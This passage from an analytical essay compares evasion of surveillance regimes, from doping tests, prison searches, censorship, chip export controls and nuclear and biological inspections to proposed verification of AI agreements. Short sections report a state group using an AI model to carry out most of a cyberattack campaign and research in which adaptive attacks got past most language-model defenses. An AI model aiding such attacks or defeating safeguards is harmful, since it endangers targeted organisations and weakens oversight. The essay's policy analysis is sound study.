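In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues obtained one at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea. They approached 1,290 athletes, and 1,203 agreed to take part. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell on the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about it. Otherwise, the athlete said whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question the athlete had answered, so an honest "yes" did not identify anyone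 as having doped.

About 67 percent of the athletes should have received the doping question, and about half of the others should have answered "yes" to the harmless one. The researchers used the total number of "yes" answers to estimate that 43.6 percent had doped. Some athletes answered suspiciously fast, and leaving out the fastest 30 percent or more reduced the estimate to about 30 percent. Drug tests at the same championships caught two of the 440 athletes tested, or 0.5 percent.

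The survey result is disputed. The same athletes also answered a second survey, in which they counted how many of five statements were true, one of them about doping. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, used it to estimate that 21.2 percent had doped, and found signs that nearly a third of the athletes had not followed the instructions. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes probably lost count. At another event, the second method had put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6 percent, when other research suggests about 70 percent. This is a strong objection to the 21.2 percent estimate, but it does not prove the higher estimate from the first survey.

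The dispute hardly matters for a regime that has to catch violators. If the 440 tested athletes were typical, the tests caught the following shares.

| Estimate of past-year doping | Expected dopers among 440 | Share caught by the two positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 43.6% | 192 | 1.0% |
| 30% | 132 | 1.5% |
| 21.2% | 93 | 2.1% |

By any of these estimates, the tests missed about 98 or 99 percent of dopers. Some of them had probably stopped long enough before the championships for the drugs to leave their bodies. But stopping in time is also a successful adaptation, because the athletes chose when to take the drugs and the testers could detect them only for a short time afterwards.

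Daegu was not unusual. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* puts positive tests at about 1 percent a year. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* reports a pooled estimate that 14.3 percent of competitive athletes doped in the past year, although the underlying surveys define doping differently and many respondents ignore the instructions.

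In 2011, athletics introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time instead of looking for a particular drug. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analyzed 3,683 blood samples from the 2011 and 2013 world championships, where officials tested every competitor. They had expected the passport to reduce blood doping, but their estimate of its prevalence among endurance athletes fell only from 18 percent in 2011 to 15 percent in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2013 figure may also be unreliable because those samples were analyzed by the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, whose director at the time, Grigory Rodchenkov, later admitted to helping Russian athletes conceal doping.

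Stored samples have given the testers their greatest advantage. The International Testing Agency (2022), which runs anti-doping programs for the Olympics, retested 2,727 samples from the 2012 London Games and found 73 violations. Most were found with a steroid test that did not exist in 2012, so athletes who had adapted to the tests of the time could not adapt to it. According to *Analysis of doping medallists at the Summer Olympic Games 1968–2012*, authorities retrospectively identified 74 percent of the violations affecting medals at those Games.

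Sports officials can benefit from discovering cheating ten years late, because they can still take back a medal and deter other athletes. A released pathogen can't be recalled, so a stored record would help against an attacker only if someone reexamined it before the attack. Stored records are therefore most useful against slow projects and people who make several attempts.

The comparison is unfair to a universal regime in one respect. Faiss and colleagues note that drug tests are designed to avoid accusing innocent athletes, even if that lets guilty ones escape. A regime trying to prevent mass murder could choose more sensitive tests and accept more false alarms. But even if the tests in Daegu had caught 20 times as many dopers, they would still have missed more than half.

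### Contraband in prisons

Prison officers have powers that no government has over its whole population. They control the entrances, can search cells without warning and know where every prisoner is supposed to be. A prison is therefore the closest existing thing to Bostrom's panopticon, with the important difference that not all its inmates have chosen to live peacefully.

The Urban Institute, an American research organization, studied how contraband gets into prisons and jails by surveying six state prison systems, then inspecting buildings and interviewing staff at eleven prisons and jails. The National Institute of Corrections, summarizing a 2021 study across six states, reports that the average prison recovered 34 weapons, 31 cell phones and 28 controlled substances in 12 months, or nearly two finds a week. Both visitors and staff brought in contraband, and prisons reported violations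 by staff more often.

These numbers count what officers found, so they don't measure how much officers missed. A prison that found 60 phones might have twice as much smuggling as one that found 30, or it might search twice as well. Phones are better evidence than weapons that contraband gets past the perimeter, because prisoners can make weapons from permitted objects, but someone had to bring each phone at least as far as the gate.

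The prominent role of staff in smuggling supports the worry that surveillance moves the problem to insiders. Tighter searches of visitors make an officer's cooperation more valuable, because officers have one of the few remaining ways to bring contraband in. Prisons can tolerate this because most contraband does limited harm, and officers get another chance to find a phone every day it stays in a cell. A regime trying to keep one small container of a pathogen out of a city would have far fewer chances to find it.

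### Internet censorship

China's internet censorship works differently because it does not need to stop everyone. The economists Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Temporary encouragement to read foreign news did, and the habit persisted after it ended.

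Mild inconvenience keeps most people away from foreign news because they do not want it very much, and that is good enough for the government. We can learn little from the experiment about determined evaders, who already have the motivation that the students lacked.

New restrictions on something popular can even increase evasion. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examined millions of actions by Chinese social media users before and after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014. Many Instagram users gave up the site, but the block led millions of people to acquire tools for getting around censorship, which they would otherwise have had no reason to learn to use. Those tools also opened sites that the government had blocked for years, and some previously apolitical users began reading about protests in Hong Kong.

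The censors adapt too, but false alarms limit how widely they can block. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a blocking method that the censors introduced in 2021. They reproduced its rules on a university network's traffic and estimated that applying it everywhere could block about 0.6 percent of ordinary internet traffic. The censors applied it to only some traffic, apparently to limit such damage. A government that feared a catastrophe more than angry businesses might accept that loss. People whose permitted services were blocked would then have the same reason to learn evasion as the Instagram users, and determined actors would be harder to notice among them.

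### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rule required a license for chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. About a month later, Nvidia announced a version of its leading chip that exchanged data more slowly, so it could be sold without a license. In October 2023, the government changed the rule to require a license for that version too.

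| Date | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for chips above limits on both calculating speed and data exchange | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly |
| October 2023 | Limits based on calculating performance alone | Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated more slowly |
| April 2025 | Licenses for the H20 as well | The government agreed within months to let sales resume |
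| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

Nvidia's redesigned chips were legal, but they had an effect similar to circumvention. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 rule did not. Nvidia took about a month to announce its first response to the 2022 rule, and the government took another 11 months to answer it. The chips that Chinese companies bought in the meantime stayed in China.

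Others broke the rules outright by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The controls therefore seem to have let many chips through, although they probably also made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers.

Renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers was simpler for Chinese companies than smuggling them, because they didn't have to import anything. A rule restricting this took effect on November 19, 2026 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026), more than four years after the first controls. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (*US chip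 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If that is right, the new rule could matter a great deal, but the forecast also indicates how useful this access had been.

The delays had political as well as technical causes. American companies wanted the revenue, and the government changed its position on how much China should be allowed to buy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. A determined actor may not need to evade a regime whose supporters can be persuaded to relax it.

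Export controls can work despite such mistakes because they are meant to slow a rival down, and a few thousand smuggled chips make little difference to the balance between two countries. But the same number of chips could defeat a ban on a dangerous model if that were enough to train it, and a new rule a year later would come too late.

### What AI adds to each side

AI makes stored records more valuable to watchers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous online profiles to the same people's other accounts. In their best result, the models found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. People who wrote anonymous posts years ago could not have prepared for a tool that did not yet exist.

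Evaders benefit because AI can replace accomplices. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. A project that needs ten people instead of 100 has 90 fewer potential informers, which by the earlier calculation could cut the yearly chance of betrayal from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

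The watcher also had an advantage in this case, because the attackers used a model on Anthropic's own servers and the company had records of what they asked it to do. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated for ten days and closed the accounts. A human accomplice might have kept quiet, and a downloaded model run on private hardware would have left the company nothing to examine. The advantage therefore lasts only while the models available for download are much weaker than the ones companies keep on their servers.

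Watchers who rely on AI also have to protect it from manipulation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defenses meant to stop people from misusing language models. Most of the defenses had let through almost no attacks in their original tests, which measured how well they handled attackers who knew nothing about them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

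The title states an important condition, which is that the researchers had the last move and the defenders had no chance to respond. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change its defenses as soon as it notices an attack, which might restore much of the protection. So AI most helps the side that can respond before the next attempt, but a faster watcher still has to notice that something has gone wrong.

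### Who learns from failure

An evader chooses when and where to act, so a universal regime has to be ready everywhere. That advantage shrinks when a project takes months, because the evader then has to avoid detection the whole time, and the regime needs to catch them only once.

Evaders can also learn from other people's arrests. Suppose there are ten ways to carry out a forbidden act and the regime has overlooked one. If ten people each choose a way at random, there is about a 35 percent chance that all of them fail. If each avoids the ways that led to earlier arrests, one of the ten is certain to find the gap. The regime could catch up to nine people in a row just before it fails.

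Keeping detection methods secret would prevent some of this learning. Police can announce an arrest without revealing what led to it. To deter evasion, they can publish how often they inspect while hiding what they look for. But a public trial usually requires the prosecution to explain its evidence. Secret trials would protect the methods but weaken the outside oversight that is supposed to stop officers from abusing them.

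Evaders find it harder to adapt to informers than to any sensor. A group can change its equipment after an arrest, but it still has to trust its members, and each arrest gives them another reason to suspect one another. Rodchenkov's disclosures in 2016 exposed practices in the Moscow laboratory that years of testing had not revealed. Smaller groups and AI assistants reduce the risk from informers, and a person working alone avoids most of it.

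Watchers learn mainly from their failures. Anti-doping officials developed better tests after athletes won medals with undetected drugs, and American officials wrote new export rules after companies found gaps in the old ones. Learning this way works well when each failure does little harm. If the first successful attack would kill billions, the regime has to find its gaps through staged attempts and failed plots, while its opponents can study every arrest.

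## What past inspections of states caught and missed

States are the hardest evaders to inspect because they can spend billions, close their territory to foreigners and jail anyone who talks. Inspectors have tried to catch cheating governments since the early nuclear age. They have made major discoveries, but have also failed for years at a time.

### Why the planners of 1946 distrusted inspection

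Seven months after Hiroshima, five consultants advised the US State Department on how to keep atomic energy from being used for war. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, they unanimously rejected a treaty that would ban the bomb and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

The main difficulty for inspectors was that making nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes and making it for bombs involve much of the same work, so they would have to judge intentions. One uranium plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. They would also need to know as much as the engineers who might be deceiving them, because they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.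 Experts with that much knowledge would be unlikely to want such tedious work. Each government's fear that others were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous activities, including uranium mining, the production of bomb material and research on nuclear explosives. Countries would keep most other research and the safer reactors. This would make the inspectors' job much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whereas finding one under an ordinary treaty leads to an argument about what it is for. Other countries would also have a warning early enough to act on. The plan depended on uranium being indispensable. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead, a scenario close to Bostrom's "easy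 nukes".

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and only afterwards discuss enforcement, with the veto intact. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls existed, and its own plan let it keep making them until some later stage. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

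The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Technology was not the main obstacle. A study for the U.S. Congress records that the commission's scientific committee found no reason to think effective control technically impossible. No authority like the one the plan proposed has ever existed, so nobody knows whether it would have worked or whether a great power would have taken it over.

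### Three inspections or seven

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960, according to a chronology in Time, it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

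Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the right number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Part of the dispute also came from two informal conversations held without an interpreter. The Soviets thought the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

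Science could not settle how many inspections were enough, because the answer depended on how much Moscow would have gained from a secret test and lost by being caught, which seismology cannot determine. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year, and inspectors visited some at random and always recognized a test. With three visits, a violator would face a 3 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 32 times the gain to deter a test. With seven visits, about 13 times the gain would be enough. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, so their chances of catching a violator would be better.

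In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors proposed a compromise of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his own offer because he thought inspectors would spy. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

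The treaty signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because the negotiators had narrowed it to tests that governments believed they could detect without inspections. Underground tests remained legal and continued for three more decades.

### Iraq's enrichment program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its Tuwaitha research center twice a year. The buildings they inspected occupied little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). From 1982, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on methods of enriching uranium at the same center. The inspectors' job was to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country.

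Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion. Its main plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to power a cluster of well over 100,000 AI chips. At full capacity the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, but only eight of its 70 planned main machines were running when war began in 1991.

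Foreign analysts had noticed Tarmiya but did not understand it. They knew the enrichment method Iraq was using well but had ruled it out as obsolete, because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War. Barnard and colleagues had feared a different failure, in which inspectors would miss a method they had never heard of.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the program. An American plane diverted from another mission happened to fire a few rockets at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site. On their first visit, in May, they noticed that Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, had a far larger power supply than such a factory would need. A defector then described the enrichment project.

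In June, Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of a military base for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. The inspectors went to the next base without warning. Guards refused them entry again, but some inspectors photographed about 100 trucks leaving with the machinery, even though Iraqis fired at them. Within ten days Iraq had admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

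A program this large should be vulnerable to informers. If each of its 27,000 people had an independent 1 percent chance of talking each year, somebody would almost certainly have talked within days. That yearly chance would have to be about one in 390,000 for the program to have an even chance of staying secret for ten years at full size. Many of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear the government. An estimate of how soon people in a private company will talk is therefore a poor guide to how soon they will talk in a police state.

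Inspections in Iraq were much more successful after 1991 than before. The IAEA eventually concluded that it had destroyed, removed or rendered harmless all of Iraq's physical means of producing useful amounts of bomb material, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But Iraq had accepted the inspectors' powers under duress, after its defeat in war.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it must report more of their nuclear activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples from surfaces, soil and water. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary.

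### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, was already expanding a secret biological weapons program. Part of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that also made ordinary medicines. Estimates of the whole program's workforce, spread across dozens of sites, run as high as 60,000.

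In April 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a leak, but nobody could settle the question without access to the city, and some respected Western scientists accepted the Soviet account for years.

The first detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. American and British officials pressed Moscow in private and visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the program and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed to further visits, but they ended within a few years, and outsiders have never entered its main military biological laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an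 offensive program.

The convention's members tried to negotiate an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its biological defense program.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began secret work on uranium enrichment in 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that the government was building a large nuclear site at Natanz. Its underground halls were designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies had probably noticed the site already. The IAEA's regular inspectors had not visited it, because under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived.

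Iran applied the Additional Protocol from late 2003 but stopped in 2006, after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. At about that time it began building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French intelligence agencies found it. In September 2009, apparently after realizing this, Iran told the IAEA about the plant, and a few days later the three governments announced what they knew. Fordow had not yet enriched any uranium.

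A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions and gave inspectors daily access to both plants. The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was observing the main limits. The United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. Iran began openly exceeding the limits the next year and ended the additional inspections in 2021.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations, partly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks badly damaged the plants, but they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could then no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors still had not verified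 where the uranium was when the United States and Israel began a second bombing campaign in late February 2026.

| Program | Scale | Time hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | About 27,000 people | About 10 years | Military defeat, a defector and surprise inspections |
| Soviet biological weapons | Up to 60,000 people | 14 years after the treaty took effect | A fatal leak, then a defector |
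| Iranian enrichment, including Natanz | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 17 years, though Natanz itself for about two | An exile group, probably after intelligence agencies |
| Fordow | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | About three years | Foreign intelligence agencies |

Routine inspections did not make the first discovery in any of these cases. They were much better at establishing the facts once somebody told inspectors where to look. The table leaves out any program that nobody has found, so the true average time hidden could be longer than the table shows.

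### Why innocent states also refuse access

A government that is complying with an arms control agreement may still not welcome inspectors, because inspections that prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that the inspected country becomes unsafe, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

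Their model can be simplified as follows. In each period, a state that cheats pays a cost *k* and has a chance *λ* of completing its weapon. If it fails, inspectors detect the attempt with probability *t*. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth *V*, if inspectors catch it or if the finished weapon gives it away. Success gains it *W*. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile if

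[*λ* + *t*(1 − *λ*)] × *V* ≥ *λW* − *k*.

Suppose *V* is 1, *k* and *λ* are both 0.1, and *W* is 6. Inspectors then need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If the inspected country considers it too dangerous to grant access that gives inspectors more than a 30 percent chance, no agreement is possible. With a less valuable weapon, where *W* is 4, a 22 percent chance would be enough, and the two sides could agree on anything between 22 and 30 percent.

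Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its forbidden programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspections even when there were no weapons to find. American officials interpreted his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, partly because Iraq had successfully hidden most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

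Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 invasion would not have happened if Iraq had given inspectors full access. That is uncertain, because many people in Washington also wanted Saddam removed for other reasons. But the case does show that obstruction is weak evidence of guilt when inspectors might be spies. A universal regime that treated every refusal of access as a violation could start a war against a state that was hiding nothing banned.

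Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which might have made France doubt Britain's promises to protect it.

Clever design can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, until they realized they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog follows the same principle, since the dog can detect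 explosives without revealing what else is in a bag.

### Missiles, microbes and chips

How much access inspectors need depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. As Daley recounts, it contrasts missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in place and have no civilian purpose, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector who enters the building to find out may also see a company's most valuable processes. This helps explain why countries could limit missiles but never agreed on how to inspect for biological weapons.

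AI has features of both, since a large cluster is conspicuous but its chips may serve either a chatbot or an intelligence agency. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because verification would require access to both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones, for instance through special hardware. That might help with military AI but would do little about a civilian model that is itself dangerous.

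Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records that prove a country stayed below a compute threshold might also show how often its laboratories run experiments or how quickly it could mobilize its chips for a war. As analysis improves, rivals can infer more from the same records, including ones they stored years earlier, so the inspected country releases less. This leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the other side fear spying even more.

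The history only partly supports Daley. Coe and Vaynman find that satellites made the first American-Soviet strategic arms agreement possible, because each side could count the other's missiles without asking for access. The missile sensor also made agreement easier. Better monitoring seems to help when it works from outside a country or reveals little beyond a violation, and to hurt when it depends on the country handing over detailed records.

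Daley therefore wants AI monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, in a way the inspected country can verify. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this is possible against a government's intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart suggest a partial solution, which is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing the code.

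### What happened after violations were found

Finding a violation does not by itself stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection, agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after the freeze collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed thirteen years before the 2015 agreement that limited the country's nuclear program. The Soviet biological weapons program continued for more than a decade after the United States first publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council action over the program.

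Iraq was different because it had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. Few governments would fight a war to enforce a treaty, and even fewer would fight a nuclear power. The Baruch Plan would have addressed this by removing the veto over punishing violators, one of the main reasons the Soviet Union rejected it. The AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves the problem in place, since the United States and China could each block challenge inspections at home.

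Slow responses were sometimes good enough because enriching uranium takes months or years, and a plant discovered halfway through can be dismantled or bombed. Inspectors can also remove uranium from a country, as they did in Iraq.

Inspectors would have much less time to catch a forbidden AI training run. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 H100 chips could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement in about 28 hours, less than the three days for which Iraqi officials delayed inspectors at the first military base. Copying a one-terabyte model over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and afterwards no inspector can be sure of having found every copy. Daley concludes that detecting a forbidden run after somebody has copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

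The response would therefore have to begin during training, and governments would have to agree on it beforehand. Daley suggests continuous reports from the chips, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection and rise to the loss of market access. This could work in a monitored data center, where inspectors could also have the power switched off. The authorities would first have to learn that a secret data center existed, and uncovering secret programs in Iraq and Iran took years.

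### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China, the two countries with the most AI chips, have begun to discuss the dangers of AI but have not published an agreement that inspectors could enforce. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

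The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

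None of the published commitments limits training or chips, provides for inspections or sets a penalty. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to watch how officers use their software during a real operation. The incident channel is more practical because neither side has to open its data centers. It could help keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on each government choosing to report incidents.

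Daley thinks a modest next step might be possible if both governments expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. They could agree to announce large training runs in advance and let each other check the announcements, without limiting what anyone builds. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to accept even this.

Scher and Thiergart find that most of the tools for verifying AI agreements still need years of development. That work could start before politicians agree, as it did for nuclear tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods. Governments later wrote these methods into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though the treaty has still not entered into force.
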